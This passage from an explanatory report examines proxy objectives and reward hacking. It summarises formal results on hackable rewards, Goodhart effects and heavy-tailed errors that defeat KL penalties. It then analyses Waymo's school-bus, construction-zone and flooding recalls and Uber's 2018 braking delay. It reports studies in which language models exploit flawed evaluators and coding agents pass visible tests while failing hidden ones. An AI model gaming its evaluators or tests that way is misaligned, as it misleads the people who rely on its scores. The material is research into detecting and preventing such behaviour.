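Designers often can't measure the true reward, so they may not notice such a collapse. Pan and colleagues therefore built a detection task, Polynomaly, from 74 of their traffic and COVID policies. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. A detector has to tell the two groups apart without seeing that reward.

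Each detector compares the suspect policy with one trusted policy, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable performance. It runs the suspect policy and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to the possible actions in the same situation. Two of the detectors average these differences, one using the Jensen-Shannon distance and the other the Hellinger distance. A third takes the range of the Hellinger distances over the run.

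Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing at random would score 50 percent.

| Proxy | Problematic policies | Average, Jensen-Shannon | Average, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
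| Merging: speed instead of commuting time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID: political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, and both averaging detectors did little better than chance on the blocked on-ramp. To pick the right detector, designers would need to know in advance what was wrong with their proxy. The percentages are also rough because there were so few policies per task. Pan and colleagues suggest using a detector during training to remove unwanted behaviour, but they note that the policy would then be optimising against the detector too.

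### How rarely a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however hard one optimises it. They call a proxy reward $R_1$ and a true reward $R_2$ *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two rewards are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. This is uninteresting if one of the rewards is *trivial*, giving every policy the same score, or if the two are *equivalent*, ranking all policies identically.

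In one published example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, switching to a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the value to the owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth 1 to the owner instead of 2.

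The safe proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability one half. This policy averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true value. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general in environments with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which loosely means some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards are always equivalent unless one is trivial. The proof uses the fact that a policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small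 change to the policy raises one score and lowers the other. The problem remains even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic.

With a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction, that this holds only if the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for systems with the right reward but the wrong forecasts. This matters for driverless cars because their planners score paths against forecasts. When the forecasts are wrong, even a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a safe pair.

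This standard is strict because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the pair is to come up in training. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't establish whether the resulting policy is good, bad or catastrophic.

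In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimated how often stronger optimisation of a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated many small artificial environments, paired true rewards with proxies of varying similarity, and gradually increased the optimisation pressure. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, which they call "common (albeit not universal)". This rate comes from grids and randomly generated rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often the same thing would happen with a reward that an engineer designed for driving on roads.

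They also give a geometric reason why the change can be sudden. In the space of frequencies, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. An optimiser moves across its surface in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest. For a while, this may also raise the true reward. When the optimiser reaches an edge, it has to turn, and the new direction may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

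### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how bad the result can get when a proxy omits something people care about. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but a shared limit on resources prevents the system from increasing all of them forever. The proxy includes only some of these attributes.

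One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only. The starting point and the route below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
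|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Moderate optimisation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Strong optimisation | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works, because the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint, the further losses outweigh the further gains, but the proxy keeps rising. Someone who tested the system only up to the midpoint would conclude that the proxy was good.

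The damage stops at 14.1 here because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The main condition is, loosely, that moving the world too far in any direction is impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each further increase in an attribute adds less value or uses more resources than the last, and some technical conditions are met. The argument fails if the attributes don't compete for anything. On a road they often do, since a car that keeps a larger gap to a cyclist may have to make less progress.

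They also prove a more encouraging local result. If the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the system doesn't waste resources, then a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. How small it must be depends on the situation, and the proxy needs revising as the situation changes.

### Errors with heavy tails

A proxy can also include everything that matters and still be inaccurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The effect of strong optimisation depends on how often the error is extreme. If the error is *light-tailed*, as in a bell curve, the chance of an extreme error shrinks at least exponentially with its size. If it is *heavy-tailed*, the chance shrinks more slowly, so huge errors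 are less rare.

Suppose a system accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and its designers keep raising the threshold. Suppose also that the error, the gap between proxy score and true value, is independent of the true value. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, nearly all the options that pass do so because of a huge error, and their average true value falls back to that of an option picked without any optimisation. "Catastrophic" in the title refers to this loss of all gains, which is not necessarily a disaster. If the error's tail is light enough, the average true value keeps rising with the threshold, provided that true value has no upper limit.

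Developers of language models try to limit the damage by subtracting a penalty for *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed error can defeat this penalty. For example, a policy could copy the original except once in 10,000 outputs, when it picks one that the proxy overrates by a million points. This raises its average score by 100. If the original policy produces errors that large once in a billion outputs, the divergence is only about 0.001. If the error had a light, exponential tail instead, the original would produce such outputs far more rarely, and the same change in policy would produce a divergence of about 100.

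Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. Using the best text they found in one percent of outputs would have gained about 0.026 points at a divergence of 13. But the reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of true value, and they doubt that real errors are. They give an example where the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, yet the gains in true value still vanish.

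*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses two cases without assuming that the goal and the error are independent. If both follow bell curves, possibly correlated, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under optimisation. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier work in which heavier tails lead to progressively worse outcomes, but in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. The relationship between the error and the goal can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

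That link is likely to be strong in driving. A formula that omits school-bus lights makes its largest errors on the most dangerous paths, so theorems that assume independent errors give little reassurance here.

### When more capability helps

Recent experiments, mostly on language models, have had mixed results on whether stronger optimisation makes a flawed objective more dangerous. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that models began to exploit a flawed evaluator only at a size where they could also predict what it would accept. The rate of exploitation was 48 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 65 percent for one with 14 billion.

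*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Nearly all the agents did well on the tests they could see while they worked, but the weaker models scored much lower on hidden tests of the same software. This gap was smaller for stronger models, though even the strongest had one.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests when each trend applies. It tracked small language models that switched from exploiting the reward to solving problems properly, and then often switched back. On easier problems, a model that could solve enough of them never returned to exploitation, while a weaker model did. When the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, both models returned to exploitation sooner.

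A more capable system can be able to find both the intended solution and the exploit, and which one it adopts depends partly on which scores better. A correct program can pass every test, so a model that can write one has little to gain from cheating. In the on-ramp example, where the objective is average speed, no policy that merges normally scores as well as one that blocks the ramp, so a better optimiser only makes the blocking policy easier to find.

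Jaeger and colleagues' comparison of two driving rewards fits this pattern. Using more data per training update improved the policy trained on their simple reward but ruined the one trained on an older reward, which rewarded cars for waiting at red lights. Improving the proxy can also help. Karwowski and colleagues report that Gao and others found language models' performance declined less steeply under optimisation when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

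### When a correlated proxy is good enough

Checking that a proxy is positively correlated with the true reward isn't enough to rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two were strongly correlated. Of the proxies they tested, only average speed, used in the on-ramp task, had a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same proxy, but they used a model of human drivers, who hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, whereas Pan and colleagues used policies from their own training runs.

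Laidlaw and colleagues build this dependence into their definition. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that a chosen *base policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Their theorem limits how bad this can get:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

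Each of the two $\Delta$ terms is the new policy's gain over the base policy in one of the rewards, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions, and is zero if the distributions are identical.

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and a new policy gains 1 on the proxy, a divergence of 1 from the old policy guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the old one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a tighter bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation. Their bound is 0.8 in the first case but still about −0.24 in the second.

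Both guarantees cover only policies that stick to things the base policy sometimes does. Outside that range, as Liu and colleagues note, the true reward can be arbitrarily bad whatever the correlation. Within the range, rare situations count towards the correlation only in proportion to how often they occur, so a proxy can have a high correlation over a million ordinary kilometres and still be wrong about a burning vehicle.

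### What staying close to a trusted policy guarantees

In experiments, keeping the trained policy close to the base policy prevented the worst outcomes. With a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic policy scored −1,150, which is about half the commuting time of the human-like base policy. They report results for the best penalty strength they tried, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble identifying. Staying close can also mean giving up much of the possible gain. In the COVID simulator, the best penalised policy achieved only about a fifth of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward.

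How closeness to the base policy is measured also matters. Language-model developers usually compare the probabilities of individual actions, but in a long task, small differences in action can add up to a very different situation. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by that measure, while the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. A chi-squared penalty on differences in action left the true reward at −74,800, slightly below the base policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in the states reached as well as the actions raised it to −47,600.

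Sometimes a trusted policy is available only as an imitation learned from human examples. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that keeping a system close to such an imitation is a weaker safeguard than keeping it close to the person's actual behaviour. In unfamiliar situations, the examples leave it uncertain what the person would do, so the imitation gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and an optimiser can exploit them. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that rules out any action the person might never take. This restores the guarantee that closeness to the person would provide, but in some situations it may leave no acceptable action, and the system then has to ask a human for help.

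## When one driving priority overrides another: school buses, closed lanes and police signals

A proxy objective can be dangerous even without a strong optimiser to exploit it, because two of its priorities may require opposite actions in a situation where nobody decided which should come first. For example, a driverless car should stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, and it should also keep out of the way of buses. It can usually do both, since the driver of a bus with its red lights on is not trying to leave. Engineers could therefore test either priority on thousands of streets without finding a problem.

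The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of priorities. Ten priorities form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and the right order within a pair can depend on the scene. A car should cross into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van, but not to pass a school bus that is letting children off. If the designers have not set an order, the car will still act on one. In a planner that adds up penalties, the priority with the larger expected penalty at that moment takes precedence, so the order can change whenever a forecast changes.

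### How a new forecast can flip the choice

Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, and its planner compares waiting with going. Waiting carries a penalty of 10 if the car is blocking the bus and none if it isn't, so the expected penalty is $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the car is blocking the bus. Going carries a fixed penalty of 4 because passing the bus is dangerous and illegal. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism and are not Waymo's.

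$$C_{\text{wait}} = 10p, \qquad C_{\text{go}} = 4$$

The car goes whenever $10p$ is more than 4, or $p$ is above 0.4. At first, the prediction software estimates $p$ at 0.05, so the penalty for waiting is 0.5 and the car waits. Engineers then install new prediction software without changing the objective. The new software may well be better on most streets, but in this scene it estimates $p$ at 0.9. The penalty for waiting is now 9, so the car drives past the bus.

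The penalty for going was too low all along, but nobody could have learned this by watching the car, because penalties of 4 and 400 would have produced the same driving as long as $p$ stayed below 0.4 near school buses.

Engineers could correct the forecast, which would bring $p$ back to 0.05, but the car would still pass a bus whenever a forecast went above 0.4. They could raise the penalty for passing the bus to more than 10. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, waiting for this bus would then have the lower penalty unless something else added to the penalty for waiting, such as an ambulance stuck behind the car. Or, before comparing penalties, they could discard every path that passes a bus with flashing lights. That rule doesn't depend on $p$ or the penalties, but it would also keep the car where it is if a truck were about to hit it from behind.

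### The school-bus recall of December 2025

The incident that led regulators to investigate happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation, a Waymo with no safety operator on board came out of a side street towards the right side of a bus that was letting students off. The bus had its red lights on and had extended its stop arm and its crossing arm, a bar that keeps children from walking too close to the front bumper. The car stopped at first, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove off along its left side. On the way it passed the crossing arm, near the students, and then the stop arm.

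NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October on the basis of a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained this behaviour on 10 December in recall report 25E084, which NHTSA published. The software already had features for keeping out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses, and these features had not caused the behaviour before. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it broadly in mid-September. The new predictions sometimes caused a car yielding to a school bus to treat itself as an obstruction and drive on.

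The first event that Waymo attributes to this behaviour also happened on 22 September. Waymo does not name the city, and it describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, whereas the Atlanta car stopped. In October its engineers found the behaviour while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars were passing extended stop arms. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected vehicle had it by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, the last on 14 November, while the fix was still rolling out.

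The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so the recall did not change how they drove. Before deciding on the recall, the company's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, though the report does not give the figures.

Waymo writes that the updated system no longer ranks moving out of another vehicle's way above staying put for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. It does not mention undoing the change to the predictions. In the invented example, this would mean raising the penalty for going, or ruling it out, while leaving $p$ at 0.9. The update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses that Waymo does not describe, so nobody outside the company can measure the effect of the new ranking alone.

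### Was it the prediction or the priority?

If the car was not in the way of the bus, the prediction was at fault, because a correct reading of the situation would have changed what the car did. Cars with the older prediction software had the same priorities and, according to Waymo, did not behave like this.

But Waymo never states that the forecasts were wrong, and a car can be in the way of a bus that has its red lights on. The car in Atlanta had to steer around the front corner of the bus, so it may have been standing where the bus would soon need to go. If so, the car interpreted the scene correctly but chose the wrong action because of a flaw in its objective. Either way, it should have waited, because the bus was not going to leave while students were getting off.

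The test can therefore give different results for different incidents, and the recall report has too little detail to show which result applies to each. Most likely, the objective had a flaw that did no visible harm until the predictions changed. An engineer who looked only at what was new in the August release would have found the prediction software, and could have corrected it without noticing that the order of priorities was also wrong.

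### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district's senior counsel wrote that Waymo cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the school year began, according to The Robot Report. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company believed the updates it completed by 17 November had meaningfully improved performance.

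On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The agency will also examine what caused these later incidents.

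A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny points out in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate carmakers, is also looking into the school-bus incidents. As of early December 2026, NHTSA has announced no conclusion.

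The fix may have helped more than "most incidents came after the fix" suggests, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty version was in broad use for about two months before the fix was complete, and nearly a year then passed before the query. If, hypothetically, there were ten incidents a month before the fix and two a month afterwards, there would be 20 before and about 24 after, even though the fix had cut the monthly rate by four-fifths. Outsiders cannot tell whether something like this happened without NHTSA's counts and the number of school buses the cars met. Even so, a fully effective fix should have left no incidents of the kind it was meant to prevent.

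The later incidents may also have other causes. The recall concerned cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on. In its December 2025 questions to Waymo, NHTSA defined the behaviour under investigation more broadly, to include passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, or just finishing. This definition also covers a car that failed to detect the stop arm, and reordering that car's priorities would not have helped. One event in January 2026 involved a remote human as well as the software. NHTSA could therefore find that the reordering worked and that cars kept passing buses for different reasons.

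### Between the cones

Waymo's account of why its cars drove into roadworks also involves a conflict of priorities. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 driving systems and lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp-closed signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

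Waymo explains the two groups of incidents differently. It says the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. This looks like a failure of perception, and nothing in the report suggests that the cars would have driven on if they had recognised the signs. Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to not recognising that the lane was part of a construction zone, or to both. It does not name the other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one passenger, Elliot Slade, described the car "freaking out" near a point where the lanes were merging. A planner that prioritises avoiding merging traffic might well steer into a gap between cones, but Slade's account doesn't establish that this happened.

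An observer can't tell from the car's behavior alone which of the two faults it has, or whether it has both. Suppose that staying in a crowded lane has an expected cost of 3. The expected cost of entering the coned lane is the car's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed, multiplied by the cost it assigns to driving in a closed lane. Suppose also that the correct estimate is 1 and that the designers want the cost to be 10. The car should then calculate an expected cost of 10 and stay out. In each row of this table, which again uses invented numbers, it enters the coned lane.

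| Fault | Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Cost of driving in a closed lane | Expected cost of entering | What would keep the car out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recognition | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | Correcting the probability |
| Wrong priority | 1 | 2 | 2 | Correcting the cost |
| Both | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | Correcting both |

A witness would see the same manoeuvre in every case. Only Waymo can tell the cases apart, by replaying the scene with the correct probability and checking whether the car still enters. In the last row, the car would enter even with perfect recognition, because 2 is still less than 3. The engineers would then correct the cost as well. If they corrected only the cost, the car would still enter, because a probability of 0.2 times a cost of 10 is also 2.

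According to Waymo, the new software addresses both faults by recognising freeway construction zones better and "more appropriately" ranking them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in such a zone, which should reduce the danger even when detection is uncertain. Other changes better identify planned roadworks in advance and let remote staff do more to help a car that has entered them.

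Waymo twice kept its cars off some or all freeways while it worked on this. The first restrictions followed the Phoenix events and lasted until it had added measures to improve how the cars noticed and responded to closures. After the seven later entries in the Bay Area, it imposed restrictions again. It began installing the remedy on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026), the company called its performance around freeway construction zones an "area of improvement" and stressed that the restrictions were voluntary.

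### The autumn incidents and California's ban

The cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state, described three Waymos entering an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

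A day after the three entries, a Waymo came up behind California Highway Patrol officers who were carrying out a *traffic break* on Highway 280 in San Francisco. As Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which gives crews further along the road time to clear debris or an accident. The Waymo tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

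The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways starting 11 November, and announced the ban six days later. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they can return. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions and it was working with the state to resume service. It also took its driverless cars off freeways in the rest of the country, and planned to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

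On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. One, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo still had no permanent remedy and was relying on the restriction on freeway driving in the meantime.

The repeat incidents show that the June remedy was not enough in some situations, but not which part of it fell short. Waymo's public description of the new recall, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), says that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. It does not mention priorities. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* summarises Waymo's position and adds that a car may do this "inadvertently". That word fits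 a car that failed to recognise the closure better than one that chose the closed lane to avoid something else, but one word in a summary is weak evidence.

The traffic break is harder to classify. If the software identified the patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles, overtaking them made sense, although using the shoulder did not. If it detected that the police were holding everyone back and went ahead anyway, its objective ranked progress above obeying the police. Hogan leans towards the first explanation and suggests that the software couldn't interpret an unfamiliar situation. The video shows only the car's actions, which are consistent with both explanations.

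The right order of priorities is also less clear for traffic breaks than for school buses. Every state's traffic law includes the rule about flashing red lights, so before the first car drove in Atlanta, the designers could have ranked it above keeping out of a bus's way. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, worked out from the weaving patrol car that he should stay behind it. Designers can't foresee every arrangement that police or road crews might improvise, so they can't rank the priorities for all of them in advance.

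### A flooded road

Public descriptions of two other recalls in 2026 do not identify a conflict of priorities, though both look like one at first. The earlier recall concerned a flooded road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. On 20 April an empty Waymo reached a section that was too deeply flooded to cross. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially" impassable water, slowed down and drove into it. The recall covered 3,791 systems.

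The car detected the water, but the word "potentially" leaves it unclear whether its perception or its objective was at fault. If the car estimated only a small chance that the water was too deep, the fault would lie in its estimate of the depth, and a correct one might have stopped it. If it estimated that the water was probably too deep and still drove on, its objective gave too little weight to the danger. Waymo does not give the estimate.

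Avoiding a rear-end collision may have been a competing priority. Waymo limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where another vehicle may hit a car that stops suddenly in its lane. A planner that weighed this risk against an uncertain flood could slow the car without stopping it. That would be a poor compromise, since a car that drives slowly into deep water can still lose control. But this is a guess about the mechanism, and the recall report doesn't mention traffic behind the car or any order of priorities.

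On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy did not change how the car weighs competing priorities. It works whether the fault is in the estimate or in the objective, because the car no longer has to make the choice, so outsiders can't infer from it which was wrong. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

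### An officer out of sight

The other recall filed on 19 November concerned intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November.

The car apparently had its priorities in the right order at first, since it obeyed the officer. The problem seems to have started when it lost sight of the officer. According to Rivers, cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car would have stayed stopped with an unbroken view, as seems likely, the test suggests a failure to keep track of the scene rather than a flawed objective.

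Designers have to decide how long a signal lasts. An officer's instruction to stop still applies when a truck drives between the officer and the car. But a car that waits indefinitely after the officer has left will block the intersection. A suitable rule might keep the instruction in force until the car sees that the officer has left or has signalled again. It is unclear from the public account of the recall whether Waymo's old software had such a rule, or what the update changed.

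### What the filings leave unexplained

The form that manufacturers send to NHTSA has a section for the cause of the defect. Waymo left that section blank in the school-bus, construction-zone and flooded-road reports, and put what explanation it gave elsewhere in the form. The school-bus report describes all its events in terms of priorities, while the construction-zone report does so only for the seven in the Bay Area.

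None of these cases reveals whether the priorities were hand-written or learned. A "priority" could be an engineer's explicit rule, a weight in a scoring formula, or a company's after-the-fact description of a habit that a model learned from examples or rewards. In the school-bus report, Waymo writes that the system "reasoned that it should proceed", which would fit any of these possibilities.

How far engineers can trust a repair depends on whether the order of priorities is an explicit rule or something a model learned. They can reverse the order in an explicit rule, read the new version and check when it applies, though it could still fail if the software doesn't detect the lights or the stop arm that should trigger it. To change a learned order, they have to retrain the model with new examples or rewards, and the new order may not hold in scenes that differ from those in training.

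The reports also leave out what the cars' other safeguards did. Waymo has described a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against traffic laws, which prohibit passing a school bus with flashing lights. Either that layer was not in use on those cars, it didn't recognise the violation, or something else overrode it.

Regulators and Waymo disagree mostly about how much the incidents matter. The DMV treats repeated entries into construction zones as dangerous even if no one has been hurt. Waymo presents its recalls as voluntary and part of a normal safety process, points out that neither the school-bus nor the closed-lane events led to a collision, and cites a lower overall rate of injury-causing crashes than human drivers have. Neither position depends on whether the fault lay in the cars' perception or their priorities. NHTSA may have to settle that question for the school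 buses, because its recall query is meant to establish what caused the incidents that happened after the fix.

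## When a safety measure is wrong for the situation: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Some safety measures in a driverless car operate only when something has gone wrong, and each has its own proxy objective. For example, a rule that moves the car to the side of the road after a collision has the proxy objective of clearing the traffic lane, because a car stopped in traffic can cause a second crash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 1,000 minor collisions, staying in the lane would lead to ten further injuries. Pulling over would lead to three, including one in the only case where somebody is trapped under the car. The rule prevents seven injuries overall, so its designers will see good results in nearly every test, but it is the worst available choice for the person under the car.

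Safety measures like this one contributed to two serious crashes, one in Arizona and one in California. In both cases the software had also misread the scene, which makes it harder to see what was wrong with the measure itself.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing its automated driving system in a modified Volvo SUV, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. the car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's recorded data.

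| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of the woman | Software's forecast or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
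| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

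The software forecast an object's path from its classification and its previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, it discarded the previous positions. A woman was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could forecast a crossing only after tracking someone as a pedestrian long enough to see which way they were moving.

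The car began slowing slightly 1.5 seconds before impact because of a right turn on its planned route, not in response to her.

### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly predicted a collision. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a *jerk* (the rate at which braking builds up) of more than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, or the operator took over.

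If the hazard was still there after a second, the car braked as hard as those limits allowed, but only if that could prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

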